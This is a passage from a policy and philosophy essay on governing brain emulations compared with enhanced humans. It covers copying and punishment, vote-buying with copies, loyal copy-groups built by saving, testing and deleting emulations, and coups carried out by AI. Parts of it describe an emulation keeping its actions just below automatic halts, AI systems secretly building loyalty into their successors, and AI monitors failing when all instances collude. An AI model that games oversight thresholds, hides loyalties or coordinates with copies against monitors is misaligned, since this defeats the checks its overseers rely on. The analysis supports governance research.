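Institutions can use automatic rules to stop events that move too fast for human officials, as stock exchanges already do. On 6 May 2010 US markets suffered a brief but severe fall, the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-Mini, a future based on the S&P 500 share index, lost 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices stabilised. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange and has an interest in praising its own safeguard, credits the pause with starting the recovery. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

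Regulators took much longer to respond. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings after twelve days. SEC and CFTC (2010) noted that trading happened in microseconds but that the collection of trading data was neither standardised nor fully automated. Their full report came out on 1 October, as SEC (2010) announced. The SEC introduced trial pauses for single stocks in June 2010 and approved a new mechanism nearly two years later, in May 2012. Under that mechanism, described in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, software stops trading in a stock for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a set band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds.

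Regulators could write similar rules for emulations. For example, a data centre might automatically hold an emulation's bank transfers above a certain size until a human had reviewed them. This would work best for actions that have to pass through a single system. CME could stop all E-Mini trading because every trade went through its system, but an emulation might have many ways to act. Restricting only one route could make things worse. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading while other exchanges carried on under different rules, and Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this had worsened the disruption.

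A price is also much easier to monitor than a plan. Exchanges can recognize a crash in their data, but nobody has a comparable measure that shows when an emulation starts plotting. Most traders on 6 May were trying to make money under the rules, not to defeat the halt, whereas an emulation could study a halt in advance and keep its actions just below the threshold. It could also keep thinking while its transactions were stopped. At 1,000 times human speed, a five-second pause would give it 83 minutes to plan its next move, and a five-minute pause about three and a half days. The pause on 6 May helped human traders because it gave them time to catch up. A short pause would give a faster emulation more thinking time than it gave its opponents, so the halt would have to last until humans had finished their review.

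### Why an enhanced human stays on the court's clock

Biological enhancement would not change the speed-up factor much, if at all. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that merely runs faster doesn't count as more intelligent. A more intelligent mind likewise need not run faster. An enhanced defendant might reason far better than the prosecutor in an hour, but a six-month trial would still take six months of the defendant's life. The defendant would also have to sleep while other people worked night shifts. Hobbes's assumption that equal time gives people roughly equal experience would still be true of enhanced humans, but not of an emulation that lived a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

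Intelligence can still have some of the effects of speed. If an enhanced suspect solves in one hour a problem that takes an investigator ten, the investigator is as far behind on that problem as if the suspect were an emulation running ten times faster than a human. The advantage is smaller when the work consists of travelling, waiting for replies or persuading people face to face. The police can also make up for the lead by assigning more officers or taking more time, if ordinary officers would eventually reach the answer. They could eventually work out what a fast emulation of ordinary ability had done, because a human could have taken each step of its reasoning. But a much more intelligent person might take steps that the officers couldn't follow at all, and extra time would then help them very little.

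## Copying, punishment and votes

Speed gives an emulated suspect more time before the police arrive, and copying may leave the police unsure whom to arrest. With humans this is usually clear, because each body belongs to one legal person, with one criminal record and one vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) quotes the United Nations' working definition of legal identity, which rests on facts such as a person's name, sex, and place and date of birth. Officials register these facts after a birth, and a death certificate ends the identity.

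If an emulated woman makes 100 copies of herself, all 101 have the same name, date of birth and memories from before the copying. Deleting one leaves the other 100 using the same identity. Even counting the people may be hard. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that one program can run in several places at once, that minds might merge or erase memories, and that a dormant copy might run only occasionally.

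### One fraud and 101 suspects

Suppose an emulated accountant called Ada decides on Monday to defraud a bank. That evening she makes 100 copies of herself, all of which remember the plan. On Tuesday one copy steals $1 million, puts it where the others can reach it, and deletes itself. Ada and 99 copies remain, and a court has to decide whom to hold responsible for the theft.

A court could choose to punish only the copy that committed the theft. This wrongs nobody, and it would deter a copy that wanted to go on living as a separate person. But the thief was a day old when it deleted itself, and if it thought of the other copies as itself, it lost little more than a day's memories. The plan succeeded even though the thief suffered what looks like the heaviest sentence any court could impose.

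*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to show when this rule fails. The paper is about AI agents, but the point also applies to emulations. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing her deters her. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna can confess to everything while Betty keeps the money, so the law has to punish both to deter them. A court therefore needs to know what the copies care about as well as which one acted. Ada's copies might at first be happy as long as any of them gets what she wants, then care more about themselves as their lives diverge.

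Holding Ada responsible for what her copies do would give her a reason to think hard before making any and to watch them afterwards. But it would be unfair if she had copied herself for innocent reasons, and a copy that came to hate her could ruin her by breaking the law. The rule is also easy to evade. In a 1997 mailing-list thread, *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, one contributor imagined a man who murders his wife and then duplicates himself. If the police could arrest only the original, the contributor wrote, criminals would flock to the duplication chambers. The original would go to prison while a man with the same memories and aims walked free. Evasion would be even easier for emulations, because nothing inside two identical files shows which came first.

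Anders Sandberg suggested in the same thread that all copies should be equally responsible, and punished, for what they did in their shared past. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly note that the law already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and that two recent copies may be more alike than a person and their much younger self. Ada's copies, however, share the plan but not the theft, so to punish them all, a court would have to treat Monday's planning as a contribution to Tuesday's crime. Conspiracy law does this for groups, but it usually requires an agreement between at least two people, and Ada had not yet been copied on Monday.

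Punishing everyone who shared the plan would probably deter Ada more than punishing only the thief or only the original, if she cares what happens to her copies. The survivors gain $10,000 each and have a 50% chance of being caught, so to deter them, each must lose more than $20,000 when caught. A court could take back the money and add a fine of just over $10,000. The rule is unfair to any copy that abandoned the plan on Tuesday morning or tried to stop it. A court could excuse copies that warned the bank in time, which would also give copies a reason to inform on each other. Ada could avoid the rule by copying herself before making the plan, or by starting the other copies from a state she saved on Sunday.

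Punishing every copy, whatever it knew, would close those gaps but would also punish innocent people. Courts have occasionally accepted a small injustice like this. In a Brazilian paternity case that Arbel and colleagues mention, a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was the father and neither would admit it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. That was unfair to at most one man, whereas a court that imprisoned Ada and her 99 remaining copies might be locking up 100 innocent people.

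The last possibility is to make whoever owns the hardware pay for the harm an emulation causes. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill on AI, takes roughly this approach by making the owner or user responsible for harm an AI causes. It defines "owner" to include anyone who creates, controls or operates the system. This could push a data-centre company with money to lose to check its customers, keep logs and buy insurance. But it would also punish some companies that had taken every reasonable care, and encourage all of them to spy on the emulations they host.

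Arbel and colleagues explain why holding only the owner liable isn't enough. If the law could hold only Walmart liable for an employee's murderous rampage, the employee would have no legal reason to refrain, despite being the person best able to prevent the killings. Owners can also be bankrupt, abroad or hard to find. They may not even know the emulation exists, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that AI agents can already create other agents without registering them or telling the person legally responsible. If Ada owns the computers herself, the court must again decide which Ada should pay.

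A mixture of rules would work better than any single rule. For example, the hardware owner could compensate the bank, while the copies that knew of the plan faced punishment. Arbel and colleagues propose avoiding much of the identity problem by targeting property. AI agents would act through an "algorithmic corporation", a company with identifiable human owners, and each of its legally valid acts would carry a digital certificate. A fine would take money and computing power that the agents running the company needed for their own aims, which would give them a reason to keep out untrustworthy agents.

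If Ada's copies depended on a company like that, a court could fine the company without working out which copy committed the crime. But the fine would also hurt the honest copies. And if a copy robbed the bank without using the certificate, nothing would connect the theft to the company.

### Whether a later copy is the offender

If Ada instead commits the fraud herself on Tuesday and makes her 100 copies on Wednesday, every copy remembers doing it. Courts normally punish only the person who committed the crime, so whether the copies are guilty depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers dispute.

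One answer is psychological continuity, the view that a later person is the same as an earlier one if their memories, character and intentions descend from the earlier person's in the right way. According to Pruss (2006), in *Identity and the Copying of Minds*, such theories imply that if someone copies A's personality and memories into B's brain, destroys A's brain and makes no other copies, A survives in B's body. The theories need the condition about other copies because if two copies of Ada were both identical to her, they would also have to be identical to each other, and they aren't.

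Under that condition, Ada would have ceased to exist when she branched, so if only the offender can be guilty, nobody would be left to punish. Oddly, a copy in London might be guilty or innocent depending on whether somebody had started another one in Tokyo.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that psychological connection is what matters, rather than identity. Every copy has that connection, which makes it easier to justify punishing them all. Parfit also thought that a convict may deserve less punishment as the connections to their earlier self weaken. An emulation that ran at 1,000 times human speed for a calendar year after its crime would have lived 1,000 subjective years since then, so on this view it might no longer deserve punishment by the time its trial began.

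Other philosophers tie a person to one body, which would mean that Ada was never the woman whose brain the engineers scanned and couldn't inherit that woman's convictions. But it's unclear what would count as an emulation's body. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, contrasts the idea that all copies are "you" with the idea that identity also needs an unbroken path through space. If the path had to follow one particular computer, an emulation that moved to a new server would no longer be guilty of its earlier crimes. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2015) mocks this idea with the example of a guilty robot that copies itself into a new body and wipes the old one. It also describes a robot that stores and reloads its own mind every three seconds. On this view, the robot could be punished only if it were caught before the next reload.

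Mark Walker thinks such results count against the theories that produce them. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), he argues that any account of identity that forbids branching is deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. He also rejects David Lewis's proposal that the people who exist after a split were separate people all along, sharing one body until then. His alternative relies on the distinction between types and tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. If Ada is a type, each of her copies is a token of the same person, so she can't escape punishment by copying herself.

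A reply, *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (2023), objects to treating people as abstract things and instead draws on agency law, under which one party can be answerable for what another did. On that approach, a person can be guilty without being identical to whoever committed the act. This seems more useful to a legislature because it could adopt the approach without settling what a person is. But legislators would still need to specify which relationships make someone answerable. Remembering committing the crime would be an obvious candidate, but an emulation could avoid meeting that test by deleting the memory.

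Even if everyone agreed that all 101 were guilty, a court would have to choose a sentence. Giving each of them five years would add up to 505 years for one fraud. Dividing five years among them would give each about 18 days, so offenders could shorten their prison terms by copying themselves. Each member of a gang of robbers gets a full sentence, and treating copies the same way would at least remove that incentive.

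### Buying a majority with copies

Copying also threatens elections. In a district with 1,000 voters, a voter who makes 1,001 copies of herself can outvote everyone else, provided the copies may vote and all agree. She needs far fewer in a close race. If the other 999 voters split 520 to 479 against her candidate, her own vote narrows the gap to 40, and 41 copies would win the seat.

The first emulations would be too expensive to copy for their votes. At an estimated $40,000 per hour each, running 1,001 copies for an hour to vote would cost about $40 million and use roughly half of the world's suitable chips. Cheaper computing would remove that protection. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that once minds that reliably support a cause can be mass-produced, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds.

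The simplest change is to split the vote. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their own voting power with the duplicates. Roger Dearnaley's forum post *3. Uploading* proposes the same rule, which it calls "One Upload, One Vote", and extends it to human rights and moral worth. It counts the original biological individual once, however many copies follow. The woman with 1,001 copies and each of her copies would have 1/1,002 of a vote, and she would gain no voting power by making more.

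This works well on the day of the copying but gets worse afterwards. Twenty years later, a copy might have its own job, friends and political opinions, and still have a thousandth of a vote because of something its creator did. Shulman and Bostrom themselves suggest testing any such arrangement against the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. In a later paper of tentative propositions, they add that equal status need not mean equal treatment, and that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin. But democracies usually try to avoid having a large population with almost no vote. It is also hard to see how Dearnaley's wider version could divide the right to a fair trial by 1,002, as it would a vote.

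A commenter on the post doubted that fairness requires giving copies votes, since powerless majorities have been common in history and every electorate excludes somebody. Dearnaley replied that a technologically advanced society can't safely have even a few skilled people who are angry enough to sabotage it. The commenter wondered whether this would hold for uploads, because someone could switch the troublemakers off. That would keep order, but it would give whoever controls the switch a great deal of power.

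Another remedy is to license copying. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, governments would soon restrict reproduction, either by issuing permits under a quota or by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. The same rules could apply to emulations. But a bond protects the welfare budget more than elections, because a billionaire could post it 1,001 times. A quota avoids this problem, but the officials who run it might approve copies of the government's supporters more readily than copies of its critics. Either system restricts a freedom that most people think humans should have, and neither works unless the authorities can find unlicensed copies on private computers.

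A waiting period would let new copies vote only after, say, 18 years, so that copying would gain votes no faster than having children. The rule would have to require both calendar time and time spent running. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human gets through 18 subjective years in less than a week, and if only calendar years counted, someone could save 1,001 copies on a disk and start them up on election day 18 years later. The rule would also keep the vote from people with an adult's knowledge and judgement, and a group willing to wait could still gain votes by copying.

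None of these rules limits political influence outside the polling station. A thousand copies sharing one vote could still canvass, write to newspapers and give money. A critic's *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues more generally that Bostrom and Shulman's approach is too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if the Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed only an update. This objection is weaker for emulations than for other digital minds, because an emulation starts out with human wants.

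Dearnaley doesn't expect voting rules to be enough to govern emulations. Dearnaley argues that people don't reliably wish one another well, and that emulations would share this flaw while also being able to run faster, copy themselves and improve their own minds. Dearnaley thinks only a legal system run by a trustworthy superintelligent AI could keep order among them. If so, it would be unsafe to create emulations before superhuman AI, which is the order the human-first route requires.

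### Whether the law would recognise an emulation

Elections are at risk only where emulations can vote, and several US states have moved to keep software from becoming a legal person. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, software programs, computer hardware and machines of any type from the definition of "person" in its state code, as FastDemocracy's *HB 849* records. Ohio's bill defines AI to include any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation, which seems broad enough to cover emulations, though the bill doesn't mention them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with similar laws or bills, including laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. None of these laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science.

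Under the plain wording of Tennessee's law, Ada would not be a person. Her copies couldn't vote, which would solve the problem of bought majorities. The fraud would be harder to deal with, because a court couldn't convict Ada or her copies and would have to look for a responsible human or company. The hardware's operator would also have nearly complete legal control of a mind that might be very capable, so others would need to be able to govern the operator. Anyone who uploaded would give up every right they had as a human, and Dearnaley doubts that people would agree to this unless it was the only way to avoid death.

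Legal scholars disagree about whether to keep denying AIs legal personality. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. Alexander and colleagues think that treating every future AI as an object will eventually make the law incoherent, for example when people try to marry their companion robots or leave them money. They distinguish "fictional" persons such as corporations, which the law creates and can abolish, from "natural" persons such as humans, whom the law merely recognises. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) discusses giving some AIs a legal identity as natural persons, using tests that don't depend on biology.

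An emulation has a stronger claim to natural personhood than most AIs, because it remembers being a natural person. But Alexander and colleagues would extend personhood only to systems that are "suitably individuated", and copying makes that condition hard to meet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, partly to prevent terrible mistreatment, but warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over by giving them more legitimate power.

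An enhanced human raises none of these problems. She has one body and one birth certificate, and if she commits a crime, there are no copies of her who remember planning it. An identical twin or even a clone would have her genes but not her memories, and would have to grow up before voting. Jaynes (2021), in *On human genome manipulation and Homo technicus*, argues that societies will need legal categories for people altered by technology, including people with edited genes. Those categories might change her rights, but a court would still know whom to try, and election officials would still count one vote.

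## Groups of copies with the same loyalties

Copies of an emulation could swing an election if they all voted the same way, and could do far more if they were all willing to die for the same cause. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects such groups to do well in business, war and government, and thinks they would make it easier for a single power to rule the world.

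Copies of a person form a superorganism only if they put the group's orders above their own lives. They could disagree about everything else. Two copies of a selfish man have the same character, but each wants to save his own life and might betray the other to do it. A commenter on Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), notes that emulations who all put the individual first, or who are all psychopaths, would gain little from having that in common.

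### Saving, testing and replacing

Shulman describes how someone could produce that loyalty on purpose:

1. Save the state of an emulation whose motives look right. Every copy made from that file starts with the same motives.
2. Run copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and watch what happens inside the software while they respond.
3. Keep the version that proves loyal and delete the rest. Different training can produce new versions to test.
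4. Make as many copies of the loyal version as there are jobs to fill.
5. After a short period of work, delete each copy and start a fresh one from the same saved state, before experience has changed its views.

An army can offer a human recruit a fake bribe once or twice before the recruit catches on. It could offer an emulation the same bribe in 10,000 variations, each time to a copy with no memory of the other offers, and learn something about every soldier it later made from that file.

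The fifth step works best if the copies accept deletion. Some people probably would, and the recruiter has to find only one of them. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might think of deletion at the end of a shift as being like forgetting a night out. However, the copy in the survey carries on from where the person stopped, while the emulation's replacement would be a sibling that never lived through the shift. People could also accept deletion without any special view of identity. A soldier who would die for a country once might do it a million times if other copies carried on the soldier's life and commitments.

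Employers might create these groups without any political aim. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An employer could save an emulated worker at her best, start a copy whenever a short job came in, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. If competition then pushed wages down to the cost of computer hardware, emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run, and those that accepted it would take over the market. A country could ban the practice, but its rivals might soon be far richer and better armed if their economies doubled every few weeks.

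### A war that kills 90% of the winners

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, who would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism that lost 90% of its members would restore them from saved states as it built new hardware with the resources it captured. Shulman compares the loss to the deletion and replacement that its members go through every day.

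The loss matters less if the group can rebuild quickly. Growing back tenfold takes about 3.3 doublings. If the hardware supply doubled every month, as in Hanson's forecast for the emulation economy, the group would recover in a little over three months. At the world economy's present growth rate, it would need about 50 years. Even if retaliation were certain, it might not deter a group that could recover in three months.

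But the example favors the attacker by assuming that the first strike works perfectly and that the retaliation spares enough computers and saved states to start again. A superorganism would be hard to deter by threatening its members' lives, but an opponent could aim at the archives instead, or threaten whatever cause the members are willing to die for. Hanson also expects emulations to fear the destruction that war brings even if they don't fear death.

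### Police, constitutions and treaties

Inside a country, the same method could supply a military, a bureaucracy and a police force whose members all hold identical political views. Those views would never change, because fresh copies would keep replacing the old ones. Shulman suggests that there might eventually be one such copy for each of the other residents. This is not feasible at present prices. If the world's suitable chips can run about 2,000 emulations, there would be enough copies to watch the residents of one large village.

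The idea would matter more if computing became cheaper, and Shulman thinks the results could be very good or very bad. A police force of identical copies might support a permanent totalitarian government, or it might stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and enforce a liberal democratic constitution. If the saved officer would rather die than help overthrow an elected government, so would every copy, and a plotter couldn't win over the force a few officers at a time.

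Shulman also describes how two hostile countries could use copies to enforce a treaty. Suppose each government consists of copies of a different person, and they have agreed not to develop some weapon. They send out inspection teams that include copies of both. The inspectors run inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose source code anyone can read, and both governments see everything the inspectors see. Any inspector can alert the world to a violation, but all messages are public and too short to hide a code. The inspectors regularly return to their saved states and forget what they learned, so a country could show them its military secrets without much fear that a rival would use the information. Enhanced humans have no equivalent of this scheme because they can't forget on request.

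### Why Hanson doubts that shared values scale

Hanson accepts that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and thinks that keeping their values the same would take a lot of effort. He observes that in nature and in human organisations, values match closely on small scales and much less closely on large ones. They match more closely among the parts of one brain than among the members of a family, and more closely within a team than within a nation. If shared values were easy to maintain and very useful, one would expect more of them in large groups.

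Keeping copies' values the same can mean giving up some specialisation. Suppose one copy of a woman trains as a surgeon and another as a tax inspector. Each learns habits that suit her work, and there may be no way to merge the two minds afterwards. Their values may drift apart too, because values may not be separate from the parts of the mind that training changes. An organisation could avoid the drift by using a single version for both jobs, but the version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. The organisation would also lose much of the innovation that comes from letting people adapt. Hanson argues that genetic and cultural evolution have already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so using loyalty tests to push them further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility.

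Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes at lower cost. Farmers with no devotion to a collective have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. An emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. The copies would need property rights anyway to protect them from other people's copies, and extending an existing legal system to dealings within a group would add little expense. Hanson concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than humans do, but that nothing in Shulman's paper shows they would grow to cover a civilisation. As an exception, he allows in an addendum that workers who do the same range of tasks will find it a bit easier to agree, because they will probably all be copies of one intensely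 trained emulation.

Hanson also says that even perfectly matched values are consistent with poor coordination, and experiments with language models give this some support. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had AI agents write software to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager and eight programmers shared it, all running on the same model and working toward the same goals. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The agents in teams kept to their own assignments and often ignored problems they would have fixed if working alone. The gap closed when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and gave one programmer the authority to fix anything.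 If emulations behaved similarly, poor coordination would be a minor problem for a group of copies, which could mostly fix it by changing how it assigned roles and authority.

Shulman and Hanson are partly arguing about different things. Shulman's claim that superorganisms would dominate the economy requires loyalty to be worth its cost in most kinds of work, including work that changes constantly, and Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that. But a copy group could be very hard to govern without dominating the economy. It would need one suitable person to copy, tests that this person can't fool, and enough copies to fill a few crucial posts. Guarding a building changes little from month to month, so a guard restored from last month's file is nearly as good as one who remembers the month. A ruler who wants loyal police can accept inefficient ones, because the police have no competitors to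 drive them out of business.

Hanson's alternative also needs someone to enforce the contracts. If all the enforcers are copies of one person, everyone else's property is safe only while those copies choose to protect it. His argument therefore requires the police and courts to keep including copies of different people, and he expects society to have reasons to ensure this. In a later post, *Cooperate or Specialize*, he points out that family clans cooperated very well in farming societies, but that industrial economies had to suppress them because they favoured their own members over better-qualified outsiders and discouraged people from moving to new jobs and cities. Copies of one person would have even stronger reasons to favour each other, so he expects firms and cities of emulations to watch for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one group.

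That is plausible for firms, which lose money when they hire the wrong people, but it is less reassuring about governments. Hanson expects strong central rulers among emulations partly because a ruler could put short-lived copies in high-trust roles, which is the nepotism everyone else would want to prevent.

### Doing without other people's obedience

Even a dictator now depends on willing helpers, as Hart stressed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems that obeyed one person could replace soldiers, officials and workers, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, and the ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the coup.

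The change would not have to be complete, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The loyalty could also be hidden. A company's chief executive could have AI systems secretly build their own allegiance into the next generation, and thousands of systems that seem separate might all come from one compromised model.

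Much of this applies to emulations too. One saved state could staff a whole ministry, and every official would have any loyalty hidden in that saved state. Emulations would be dangerous sooner in one respect, because guarding a palace or running a censorship office takes only ordinary ability, which they would have from the start. Forethought's scenarios involve AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy. Like AI systems, emulated soldiers would still need robot bodies.

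AIs and emulations differ most in where their loyalty comes from. Developers can train an AI to obey, but an emulation starts with an adult's conscience and opinions. A would-be dictator would have to find someone willing to obey, and then find a state of mind in which that person stayed willing. With enough candidates and Shulman's tests, this looks much easier than winning over a whole army.

Copies of one person could keep a plot secret more easily than different people could. Suppose a plot needs 100 accomplices, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If they are copies of one person and all decide alike, the chance is 95%, and the plotter could raise it further by rehearsing the request on test copies and then deleting them. Real conspirators watch each other and may all lose their nerve together,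 so they aren't independent and 0.6% is probably too low. Still, an enhanced human who wanted to seize power would have to trust other people, any of whom could expose the plot.

Whom the copies serve also matters. A critic of Hanson at Econlib argues that if emulations are as docile as robots, they will belong to their human owners' teams and have no reason to form their own clans. The danger would then be a human with an obedient workforce, as in Forethought's report, rather than a group with its own aims. Either would be hard to control with ordinary checks, but police could at least arrest a human owner.

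Shulman has since discussed the same problem for AI in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He says that once machines make up most of the security forces, democracy will depend on their loyalties. They would have to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to, and also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. He wants rival political factions to audit the machines' motives jointly and approve them by a large majority. With emulations, the factions would have to approve a person, and a parliament might find it easier to agree on a list of rules than on whose mind to copy for the police force.

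### A thousand people or a thousand copies

Suppose, purely for illustration, that any one mind has a 1% chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would try to seize power or kill large numbers of people if it could. In a varied group of 1,000 enhanced people, whose characters are independent of each other, the chance that none is dangerous is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. On average, ten will be dangerous, leaving 990 others who can check them.

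A thousand copies of one person also include ten dangerous minds on average, but there is a 99% chance that none are dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them are. If all of them are dangerous, nobody in the group is left to object.

Which group is safer depends on how many dangerous minds it takes to cause a disaster.

| Dangerous minds needed | Chance that 1,000 independent people include enough | Chance that 1,000 copies include enough |
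|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 1% |
| 10 | about 54% | 1% |
| 20 | about 0.3% | 1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1% |

If one person could make and release a deadly virus, the enhanced group would almost certainly contain somebody willing to do it, and the copies would be about 100 times safer. If the disaster is a coup that takes 100 conspirators, the enhanced people are safe and the copies still pose the full 1% risk. Decent enhanced people can therefore deal with the psychopaths among them when a crime needs many people or can be stopped in time, but they can do little about a crime that one person can finish alone.

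Testing helps a group of copies more than a group of enhanced people, provided it happens before copying. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous minds and never rejects a safe one. Testing the person to be copied reduces the chance of 1,000 dangerous copies from 1% to about 0.1%. Testing all 1,000 enhanced people reduces the average number of dangerous ones from ten to one, but leaves a 63% chance that at least one gets through. However, if a dangerous person fools the test before being copied, all 1,000 copies will be dangerous. The result also depends on who sets the test. A dictator would screen out the honest candidates, and an accurate test would then do harm.

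Copies that live long enough will become different from each other, and some might then turn on a leader whom the others still follow. Regularly replacing them with fresh copies prevents this. It keeps members of a good group from turning bad, but it also keeps dissidents from emerging in a bad one.

Copies also can't do much to check each other. Shulman notes on the Dwarkesh Podcast that many AI safety schemes rely on one AI to police others, which fails if all of them want to take over and see a chance to coordinate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary mistakes. It measured how often pairs of AI agents failed together and concluded that adding a second instance of the same model "buys almost no independent evidence". An emulated auditor who is a copy of the accountant will probably be convinced by the same excuses.

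Drawing the copies from several people would help. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and let no single person command enough of it for a coup. Similarly, a police force of emulations might have 100 copies each of ten different people. The chance that at least one of the ten is dangerous rises from 1% to nearly 10%, but if only one is, that person's 100 copies would face 900 other officers. If the ten are independent, the chance that all are dangerous is one in 10^20. They would be less independent if the same official had picked all ten for the same qualities.

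### When enhanced people resemble each other

Enhanced people wouldn't be fully independent of one another either. They might come from one clinic, attend one school, or join a single project that recruits for a particular outlook. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the whole programme goes wrong, for example because its founders teach the children that ordinary people don't matter. If it does, 30% of the members become dangerous. If it doesn't, only about 0.4% do. Each member still has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the group contains about ten dangerous people on average.

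There is still a 98% chance that at least one member is dangerous, and now also a 2% chance of a faction of about 300 people who probably know each other. For a coup that needs 100 conspirators, this group is twice as risky as the 1,000 copies, because the chance of a shared failure in this example is 2% instead of 1%. But in this group's bad case, about 700 members are not dangerous and are as clever as the faction, whereas in the copies' bad case every copy is dangerous. How much those 700 would help depends on how closely the whole group sticks together.

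People with identical genes would still be less alike than copied minds. In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of notes, the writer Gwern puts the heritability of psychological traits at roughly 50%. Gwern expects clones to resemble each other in intelligence and personality but to disagree more about politics, which helps if the worry is a political conspiracy. Embryo selection by ordinary parents would produce far more variety than cloning.

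Groups that seem varied can still share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. Language models learn from much the same text, and enhanced children might likewise learn from the same few teachers and admire the same few people. Raising them in different families, schools and countries would make their errors more independent, but this would have to start decades before anyone could tell whether it had worked.

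## Growing up and dying as limits on power

A child from a selected or edited embryo needs 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. This delay limits the power of enhanced people by giving schools, lawmakers and rivals time to adapt. Enhanced people also grow old and die, and their power then passes to someone else. An emulation of an adult can work from the day it first runs, and it doesn't age.

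### Twenty years of warning

Suppose two projects succeed in the same year. One produces 1,000 enhanced babies a year, who start work at 22. The other can afford to run ten emulations at first, and the number it can afford triples every two years, roughly in line with the past growth of processing power.

| Years since the first success | Enhanced people born | Enhanced people at work | Emulations at work |
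|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 7,000 | 0 | 270 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 0 | 2,430 |
| 22 | 23,000 | 1,000 | about 1.8 million |

Hardware may not improve that fast for 22 years. But emulations could multiply much faster than the table suggests, because companies build data centres for other purposes. If brain scanning turned out to be the last obstacle, the owner of a large data centre could fill it with copies of the first successful emulation as soon as the files loaded.

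By the sixth year, teachers would be meeting the first enhanced children. By the tenth, people would have a fairly clear idea of how clever the children were and some evidence of how they treated others. A country that votes every five years would hold four elections before any of them took a job. Other countries could start their own programmes, so the first enhanced adults would soon have rivals only a few years younger.

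The delay helps less if a problem appears late. If the first group seemed fine until the age of 22 and then turned out to be dangerous, another 22,000 people from the same programme would already be alive, with full human rights. A government could stop further births but could do little about those people. The delay also helps only if outsiders know about the programme. If a state raised a few hundred enhanced children in secret, outsiders could not use the 22 years to respond.

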